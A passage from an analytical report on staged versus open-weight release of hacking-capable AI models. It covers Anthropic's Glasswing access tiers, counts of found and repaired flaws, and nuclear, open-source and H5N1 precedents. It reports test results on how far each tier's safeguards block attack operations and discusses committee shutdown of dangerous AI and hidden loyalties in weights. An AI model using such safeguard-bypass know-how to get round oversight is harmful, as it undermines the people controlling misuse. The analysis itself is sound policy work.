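The buffer can also end without a new release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people can improve an existing model by letting it compute for longer or by building better software around it. One such technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An open-weight model that was too weak to be dangerous when its developer tested it could therefore become dangerous later.

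Özcan and colleagues would extend staged access to open weights. They want developers to restrict access to a model until there is credible evidence that they can control its risks, and only then publish the weights. But developers share no standard for this decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Developers also cannot recall weights once they publish them. Z.ai gave its security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Two weeks is long enough to report a flaw but often too short to get a repair installed.

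### Who gets in

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

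The first expansion, in June, added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on most of these partners' software could affect over 100 million people. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, but the Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO (cited in 9to5Mac, 2026). Without a full list, outsiders can't tell which countries or sectors are missing.

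In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams weaker models with fewer restrictions. The new programme has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. A "red team" attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test them.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
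|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigate attacks, analyse malware, confirm flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity, nature of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised test attacks, write attack code | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Also proof of professional testing, background checks on staff | Two weeks, currently longer |
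| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | None |

An independent researcher needs a paid subscription, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can qualify for the second level if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. With some exemptions, everyone must let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that existing Glasswing members moved into the third level.

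The access levels differ greatly in what they allow. Todd reports that on a test of long hacking operations, the public model's safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. For attacks of this kind, protection against misuse of Red Team Access therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right people and watching them.

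OpenAI put more emphasis on individuals from early on. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which admitted Hugging Face after the July intrusion, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI then added higher access levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Organisations must accept special terms and explain how they would use the models, according to OpenAI's application form.

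However, the strongest models still go to fewer people first. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Smaller defenders may therefore have to wait again for each new model, even if they have access to the previous one.

Important defenders are not guaranteed early access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after Glasswing began, CISA, the US agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, still had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other government agencies did. Foreign defenders also face uncertainty over US export controls. Anthropic disclosed that the US government had once used them to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

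### Many flaws found, few repaired

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious or critical. Todd writes that this count comes from a survey of only some partners, fewer than half of whom said how many flaws they had repaired. The count is good evidence that the models find many flaws, but weak evidence of how much safer the partners became.

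More is public about the flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, because the company keeps a ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Citing the same review, Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. In the eight weeks before the November update, the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes, which VulnCheck calls a "staggering failure".

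That judgement is too harsh, because most of the findings had never reached anyone who could repair them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects. Maintainers, including some who never replied to Anthropic, had published repairs for 629 of them. That is about 12% of reported flaws, whereas dividing 217 by all findings gives 0.6%. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of the review.

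Even so, 12% is low, and Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck comes after flaws are found. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but that people had been able to check only about 6,000. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. By then it had begun sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, nearly 5,000 in all, according to Cornelißen.

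This moves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By VulnCheck's count, the developers of curl, which transfers data for a vast number of other programs, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. About one in four of the assessed reports was real. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week, and needs one hour to check a report and four to repair a real flaw. If every report is real, the volunteer repairs two flaws a week. If one in four is real, each repair takes eight hours, including four hours of checking, and the volunteer averages only 1.25 a week.

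Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings were valid, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to repair. The severity of the findings is also disputed. Cornelißen reports that in one analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as serious or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers who can repair only a few flaws to tell which ones matter.

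Checking flaws before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's project, KIberschutz, confirms each flaw before contacting a maintainer and supplies evidence with the report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. The project is small and its founder reported these figures himself, so the rate might not hold at Anthropic's scale. Still, the contrast suggests that many maintainers will act on a report they can trust.

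Large companies can increase their repair capacity much more than volunteers can. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. But its customers then have to install the repairs, and many organisations were already behind. Across 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of unrepaired serious and critical flaws were at least 90 days old, according to data from the security company Detectify reported in Zorz's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). This count excludes flaws that firms have already repaired, so it doesn't show how long a typical repair takes, but it does show that firms leave many serious flaws open for longer than some head starts last.

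### Why a steady share still means more attacks

By mid-November 2026, public catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of a larger total still means more exploited flaws. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they exploit 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had mostly uncovered obscure flaws of no use to attackers, the share should have fallen by about half. The steady share suggests that the additional flaws are roughly as useful to attackers as the earlier ones. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 also support this, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%.

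The number of exploited flaws is still only a rough measure of harm, because one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones. Attackers would also have used some of these flaws even if no catalogue had listed them. But publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, which puts anyone who has not installed the fix in more danger than before.

By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. At the usual rate, they would have exploited about six. Early repairs could explain the difference, but so could chance, or the fact that many of the flaws were new and attackers had had little time to use them.

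Repair capacity limits how much a longer head start can help. Suppose a project can repair 10 flaws a month and used to learn of 8, but a better model now finds 50. Repairs rise to 10 a month, so after six months the project has repaired 60 flaws and knows of 240 more. If the model found 100 flaws a month, the project would still have repaired 60. It would gain more from another programmer, a model that writes reliable repairs, or a better way to choose the 10 most dangerous flaws.

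Meanwhile, other people can find the unrepaired flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. In most of these cases that was presumably another defender, which is harmless. But if independent defenders with good tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably will too.

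### Large companies first

One objection to these programmes is that they favour companies that already have the best defences, such as Apple and Google, which employed large security teams before Glasswing. But a rural hospital without such a team runs software made by these companies, so a fix at the source protects it without requiring it to use Mythos or hire anyone. Starting with the maker of a common operating system makes sense because one flaw in it can expose millions of organisations.

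This protects the hospital only if it installs the repair, and only against flaws in other people's products. It doesn't help with software written for that hospital alone or with accounts with too many permissions, which were one of the main weaknesses at Hugging Face. For those problems, the hospital needs a tool it can use itself or someone to use one on its behalf.

Anthropic now offers a way to help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), security products can run Mythos 5 in the background and give customers only a finished result, such as a suggested repair or an alert, so customers can't ask the model to write an attack. This is a promising way to reach organisations without specialists, but a suggested repair also reveals where the flaw is, so the seller still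 has to check that customers scan only their own systems. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but the credits pay for computing, and volunteers mainly lack time.

Small defenders may also get access too late. The first Glasswing partners had a Mythos model from April. Large corporate customers could run Mythos 5 on their own code through Anthropic's scanning product from August, but independent researchers and small utilities could not apply for direct access until October. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests. The largest companies therefore had about seven months to prepare, and the smallest had less than two. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so a programme that takes six months to reach small defenders leaves them little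 time to prepare.

Anthropic can fairly reply that admitting everyone in April would have shortened the buffer for all. Approving more users also gives criminals more accounts to steal. The company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If it approved 300,000 and one in 10,000 lost control of its account each year, attackers would gain 30 accounts a year. Anthropic could cut off each account once it noticed the theft, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. A programme of this size could therefore be much safer than publishing the weights, even with imperfect vetting. Developers could speed up admission by preparing the security checks before a model is ready, so that small organisations are already approved on the first day.

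### Who decides

Vetting also gives a private company power over who can use its tools to defend themselves. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It might have good reasons in every case, but it competes with some of the companies that apply, and the US government helps review applications for the highest level of access. A foreign power company might reasonably hesitate to rely on a tool that Anthropic or the US government could switch off during a crisis.

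Staged access requires somebody to decide who gets access, and Anthropic publishes its main criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after a week. They can also apply to OpenAI's programme. Open-weight models are a last resort, as they were for Hugging Face when hosted models refused to help. But having two companies under the same government is only a partial safeguard, and rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. Governments could require written reasons and a quick outside review, or reserve some places for public agencies, hospitals and foreign computer emergency teams, with someone other than the developer choosing who fills them.

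### What a fair test would measure

A good test of early access would measure how much less an attacker can do once similar models are widely available. Counting the flaws found is less useful, because the count rises even when nobody repairs them. When an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview, researchers could try it, with permission, on 100 systems whose software early-access defenders had scanned and 100 similar systems with unscanned software. They would have to test the versions that organisations actually run, since a repair only protects a system once it is installed. If the model broke into 20 of the first group and 40 of the second, the head start would have halved the number of successful break-ins, whereas equal numbers would mean it had made no difference.

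But the two groups would have to be comparable. Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, and those partners may already have been better protected. When a programme has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could set the order by lottery and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. Red Team Access already has a queue. A third group could get an ordinary public model and money for extra programmers, to test whether early access achieves more than spending the same sum on repairs.

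The test should also count stolen accounts, attacks by approved users, and intrusions at organisations that the programme rejected or kept waiting. Results for small organisations and poorer countries should be reported separately, since an average could hide that a few companies gained a lot and everyone else gained nothing. Developers would also have to make access conditional on partners reporting their repairs.

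## The record of nuclear technology, open-source software and pathogen research

Nobody has run such a test for AI, but other fields have a longer record. Governments spread civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. Programmers let anyone check their code, a precedent that Meta and the signatories of the open-weights letter cite for AI. Virologists published how they had made a dangerous flu virus spread through the air. In all three fields, people argued that sharing would make the world safer, and some of the results are now visible.

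### Reactors in return for restraint

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a nuclear bargain called "Atoms for Peace" in 1953. The United States and other suppliers would provide reactors, fuel and training to countries that agreed to use them only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects sites to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the bargain nearly universal from 1970. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, according to *At What Cost Perfection?*, they demanded cooperation in peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers.

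The bargain is dangerous because the same equipment can serve civil and military purposes. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and the plants that produce this fuel can also enrich uranium to the 90% or so needed for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be separated from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant and used in bombs instead. Early suppliers were careless about these risks. Hymans (2011) notes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that they exported large amounts of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear device, which it had developed with the help of a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water.

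### Whether civilian aid led to bombs

The best-known statistical case against the bargain is *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk, because it gives a country expertise that makes a bomb look achievable.

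*The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, contains an earlier version of the analysis and gives the size of the effect. He followed each country year by year and used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor changes the rate of an event among countries that have not yet experienced it. After he allowed for wealth, industry, conflict and political system, each additional agreement raised the rate of starting a weapons programme by 11% and the rate of acquiring a bomb by 12%. Having a long-standing rival raised the rate of starting a programme by 868%, so insecurity mattered far more than any single agreement.

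Countries accumulate agreements, however. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, which is often given as the year it began its weapons programme. Fuhrmann adds the eight increases of 11% to get 88%, but increases in a Cox model multiply, so the total is about 130%. If a typical country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, an increase of 130% raises that chance to only about 0.5%.

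The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical controls. Without them, each agreement raised the rate of starting a programme by less than 2%. The number of agreements is a rough measure of help because some agreements lead to little of it. Germany had 171 by 2000, Japan 122 and Italy 112, and none of the three pursued a bomb in the period.

The most serious difficulty is selection, since states may seek civilian nuclear help because they want weapons. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 secretly want a bomb, and half of them will start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. The other 90 never start one. Eight of the 10 obtain civilian aid, as do 18 of the 90. Among the 26 countries with aid, four start a programme (15%), and among the 74 without it, only one does (1.4%). Aid appears to multiply the risk elevenfold, although in this example it has no effect.

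Fuhrmann's results suggest that this problem is real. States pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Controls for rivalry and conflict remove some of the bias, but researchers cannot control for leaders' private intentions.

Other researchers disagree about which kinds of help are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig, who responded to the 2009 article (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*), had blamed only "sensitive" help, such as exports of reprocessing technology. According to Hymans, Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and some linked civilian aid to fewer bombs. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that his models left out a third factor.

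In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the most widely available source of help, the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. They found that states were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. This fits the idea that the content of the help matters more than the amount. But a government that already wanted a bomb would be especially interested in the fuel cycle, so selection could explain this result too.

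### Why power reactors seldom led to weapons

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. If only operating reactors are counted, the order reverses, with a rate of 0.17% for countries with one and 0.25% for those without.

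The 0.51% rate represents about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years, and the 0.17% rate represents one programme. After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. He acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect when events are so rare. The study is therefore good evidence against a very strong link between nuclear power and weapons, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

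He suggests that two political effects offset the technical help. A public energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, which makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide. It also makes a country dependent on foreign suppliers. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, so a government caught seeking weapons could lose its electricity as well as its reputation. From 1978, the United States used this dependence to require inspections of all its customers' nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied. The other main suppliers followed in 1992. Governments that wanted to avoid such pressure had reason to seek weapons without a power programme, as Israel, Iraq and North Korea did.

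Foreign help can also weaken a weapons effort. Hymans criticises the assumption that a country gains whatever its suppliers give, citing Yugoslavia, which received generous aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls were minimal. Foreign contacts gave its scientists other career options, so they became more willing to object to the government's plans or leave for jobs abroad, and the nuclear programme eventually collapsed. One country can't establish a general pattern, but the case shows that technical training can make experts harder for a government to control.

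Much of what restrained nuclear customers has no equivalent for open-weight AI. Bomb material is scarce and physical, so inspectors can weigh it and suppliers can stop delivering it. Anyone can copy open model weights for almost nothing, and users don't depend on the developer for further supplies that it could withhold. A hosted model is closer to a reactor with leased fuel, because the provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, though they have far more legitimate users.

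Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than AI models. By one common dating, Pakistan took 15 years, from 1972 to 1987, to build a bomb, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. An attacker can use an AI model on the day it is released.

### Enough eyes on the code

Open-source software is closer to open-weight AI because copies are free and nobody can recall them. People who argue that open-source software is secure usually cite Linus's law, the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read a program, each mistake will be obvious to someone.

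Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the idea in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They used change records to identify who had changed each file in the core of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a widely used version of Linux, and compared the files with a list of known security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a flaw as files that fewer people had changed.

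This doesn't show that extra developers caused the flaws. The most complicated and important files need the most changes, and they also attract the most people looking for weaknesses, so their flaws are more likely to be known. The study also counted people who changed the code, whereas Raymond's saying is mainly about people who check it, and checking code can't add mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to use the number of contributors as a measure of safety.

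The Heartbleed flaw showed that public code can go unread. In March 2012 the makers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web traffic, released a version with a mistake. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would fill the gap with whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. A large share of the world's secure websites ran OpenSSL, and anyone could have read the faulty lines. Yet two years passed before a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake.

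Anyone could check OpenSSL's code, but hardly anyone had the job of doing so. The project had roughly one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. After the discovery, large technology companies that had relied on OpenSSL for years paid for people to maintain it and similar projects.

After the Heartbleed flaw was found, some sites repaired it faster than others. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014), which used scans of the internet, found that 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaw within a day. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates in the following month, even though a thief who had already copied a site's key could have kept using it after the repair.

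Someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in xz, a small compression program included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan first contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the program's overworked maintainer to accept help. After gaining the right to publish new versions, Jia Tan released one in February 2024 that gave hidden access to computers that used it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor a month later after noticing that logging in to his test machines took about half a second longer than it should have. By then, the altered version had reached only a few pre-release versions of Linux.

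Both sides of the access debate can use this case. Open collaboration let the attacker in, but it also let Freund, who had no connection with xz, trace the delay to its source and publish what he found. He was investigating slow software rather than looking for an attack, however, and a more carefully written backdoor might have spread to millions of servers. Closed software is not clearly safer. In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds, a closed program for managing networks, and up to 18,000 customers installed it before a security company discovered it months later.

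### How often two people find the same flaw

The value of having many people inspect code also depends on whether defenders find the flaws that attackers already know. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this and got rather different results. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that two or more parties had independently found 15% to 20% of these flaws within a year.

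In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 working attacks on software flaws that the collection's owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The flaws stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years.

Differences between the two samples explain much of the gap. Herr and colleagues used lists of reported flaws, often in popular programs where companies pay for reports. The flaws in the secret collection were probably harder to find, because its owners had little reason to keep one that others were likely to discover soon. The lower figure may be the better guide to attacks by skilled groups.

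Suppose an attacker holds 100 secret flaws. Other people's discoveries would remove about six of them in a year at the lower rate and 20 at the upper end of the higher rate, so the attacker would keep at least 80. This resembles the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides have poor tools.

Both studies predate AI that can search code well. The recent jump in duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger suggests that overlap is increasing, as the model predicts for better tools. If it keeps increasing, secret flaws will lose their value sooner, provided that someone fixes the flaws defenders find.

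Open-weight AI is harder to inspect than open-source code, which weakens the analogy between them. A programmer can read code line by line and see what it will do, as Freund did, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters this way. Outsiders can run useful experiments on the weights, but those experiments could miss a hidden loyalty.

The other difference is that people who misuse a model don't want it repaired. When the makers of OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed, website owners had good reason to install the new version because the flaw endangered them. If a developer releases an open-weight model that helps people build weapons and then publishes a safer version, the people who want weapons will keep the old one. The software analogy therefore works well for a model that defenders use to repair their own programs, but poorly for safeguards against the model's own users.

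### Publishing a flu virus that spreads through the air

By early 2012, health authorities had confirmed about 600 human infections with the bird flu virus H5N1, and more than half of the patients had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could ever do so easily. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their results to the journals *Science* and *Nature* in 2011.

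In December of that year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Officials would give the details only to people who needed them for public health. This was close to what AI developers now call staged access, but it failed for practical reasons. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, and export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to create one quickly. Poorer countries where the virus was spreading also had a strong claim to see the results.

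Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revised text made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

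Supporters of publication expected it to help with surveillance, and to some extent it did. Scientists can check samples from birds, cattle and people for the genetic changes that the two teams reported, and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed such changes for this purpose. But the same change can have a different effect in another strain, and many countries analyse few samples, sometimes weeks after collecting them. The benefit is probably modest, and nobody has shown that it led to an earlier vaccine or prevented an outbreak.

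There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers in an attack. This is only slightly reassuring, since 14 years is a short time in which to expect a rare disaster. An attacker would also have needed virus samples, a suitable laboratory and considerable skill, so the lack of known attacks may be due more to those barriers than to publication being safe.

An accidental escape may have been a larger danger than publication. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics argued that such a virus could escape from a laboratory whether or not journals printed the methods. Publication could add to this risk if it encouraged more laboratories to repeat the work. If each laboratory had a 0.1% chance of an escape per year, one laboratory would have about a 1% chance of at least one escape over ten years, and ten laboratories would have almost 10%. The American government stopped funding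 some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed under new rules in 2017.

A scientific paper resembles open weights in that people can copy it for free and nobody can take it back. However, readers of the paper had to do the difficult laboratory work on their own, whereas a capable AI model can help with each step and suggest what to do when one fails. The safe outcome after 2012 is therefore weak evidence about releasing a model with similar knowledge. A company that hosts a model can also let a vetted scientist put questions to it without handing over the model itself, whereas the advisory board had no way to let scientists use the methods without giving them the methods.

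### What people could still correct after sharing

The three histories differ in what an attacker still needed after the technology had spread, and in what others could do about it.

| | Civilian nuclear technology | Open-source software | H5N1 papers | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | High for equipment, lower for knowledge | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but large models are expensive to run |
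| What an attacker still needs | Bomb material | A flaw that someone has not repaired | Virus samples, a laboratory and skill | Computing power, and materials for a physical attack |
| Time an attacker needs | Years | Hours or days once a flaw is public | Probably months or more | Hours for some cyberattacks, much longer for weapons |
| Main remedy | Inspections and a halt to supplies | An update that users want to install | Vaccines and treatments, after months | Updates for software, slower defences elsewhere |
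| What the supplier can withdraw | Fuel and parts, but not training | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The best predictor of how sharing turned out seems to be whether somebody could still correct a mistake afterward, either by repairing what attackers would exploit or by cutting off something attackers needed. The number of people with access does not explain the results very well, since millions could read OpenSSL's code and a serious flaw still went unfixed for two years. The destructive power of the technology does not explain them well either, since civilian nuclear aid went to dozens of countries and most of them never sought a bomb.

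Flaws in open-source software could be fixed after release. Openness helped most when someone competent found a flaw and users received an update before attackers exploited it, and much less when nobody had the money or time to look. Nuclear suppliers could cut off fuel as long as their customers depended on them for it, but they lost that control when they helped a country make its own bomb material. France, for example, secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Israel acquired nuclear weapons. The H5N1 papers allowed neither kind of correction, so safety depended on the work being difficult and on nobody malicious attempting it.

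Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the H5N1 case has had no clear outcome to test it. But the pattern fits the formal models, in which the ability to make repairs and reverse a release matters more than access alone. By this standard, an AI model's ability to find software flaws is easier to release safely than its knowledge of pathogens.

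## Wider participation in the governance of AI

The nuclear bargain offered countries technology in return for accepting rules. With AI, countries can help make the rules without receiving the strongest models, so participating in governance need not give anyone dangerous capabilities. Wider participation could lower the risk by extending the rules to more developers, or raise it by making the rules weaker and slower to adopt.

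### Why exclusion can be dangerous

Suppose ten countries forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that gives practical help with biological weapons, and an eleventh allows it. A developer in the eleventh can publish such a model, and anyone in the other ten can download it the same day. Developers in the ten may also move abroad, or lobby for a weaker rule so they can compete. The rule then burdens the ten countries and gains them little more than a delay.

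If the eleventh country joins, the gap closes. Its officials may enforce a rule more willingly if they helped write it, and they have a reason to share warnings if they receive them in return. For example, a duty to report the first signs that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 might have given Hugging Face about six weeks to look for exposed access tokens before the July break-in.

Exclusion can also provoke conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states expect artificial general intelligence to let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to prevent a rival from getting it. The danger is greatest when the rival can't credibly promise not to use it for domination. Shared oversight could make that promise more believable, and might also slow a race in which each team cuts safety measures to win.

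But each new member may demand weaker rules, delay decisions or leak what it learns. If members have vetoes, one can block a rule that all the others want. The companies that know most about AI may also write the rules to suit themselves.

### When shared oversight makes things worse

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives two reasons to expect a committee of different institutions to be safer than a single institution. First, the members pool their knowledge, so they are less likely to take a risk by accident. Second, if one member might knowingly endanger the public for its own goal, such as a political agenda, the others are likely to object because they don't share that goal and would suffer from any resulting disaster.

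Critch and Krueger add that collaborative governance is "not guaranteed to be safer or more effective". Institutions that come to depend on each other can fail together, and their operations can interfere unexpectedly. They can collude against the public or fall into groupthink. They may also leave a danger they all know about unaddressed because each expects the others to deal with it. Most of the safe organisations that the two hold up as models, such as air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, are single institutions with one chain of command, so these examples support careful management more than governance shared among rivals.

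One proposal would let any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown of a dangerous AI system, which avoids the problem of vetoes, at least in an emergency. If each of five members independently has a 60% chance of noticing the danger, the chance that at least one notices is 99%. The drawback is false alarms. If each member independently has a 5% chance of raising one in a given year, the committee has a 23% chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown. That risk is reasonable when a shutdown causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but not when hospitals depend on the system.

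Emergency stops need a different voting threshold from ordinary decisions. A single member should be able to pause a system briefly, but rules should be made by majority vote so that no one member can block a good rule.

### Whether more members make a treaty weaker

States usually obey the treaties they sign, even when nobody punishes violations, and some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that most treaties ask states for only modest changes. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far states depart from what they would have done without it.

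In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Both countries will keep to a 5% cut if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, they won't keep to a cut deeper than about 37%.

The history of arms control is consistent with this. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed their nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much stricter, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced.

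Rules against oil pollution from tankers worked better once inspectors could enforce them. Limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea had little success from 1954 to 1978. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which port officials can see, and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and nearly all operators complied. The closest equivalent for AI may be inspecting chips and data centres instead of relying on developers' promises, although this would do little about models already downloaded.

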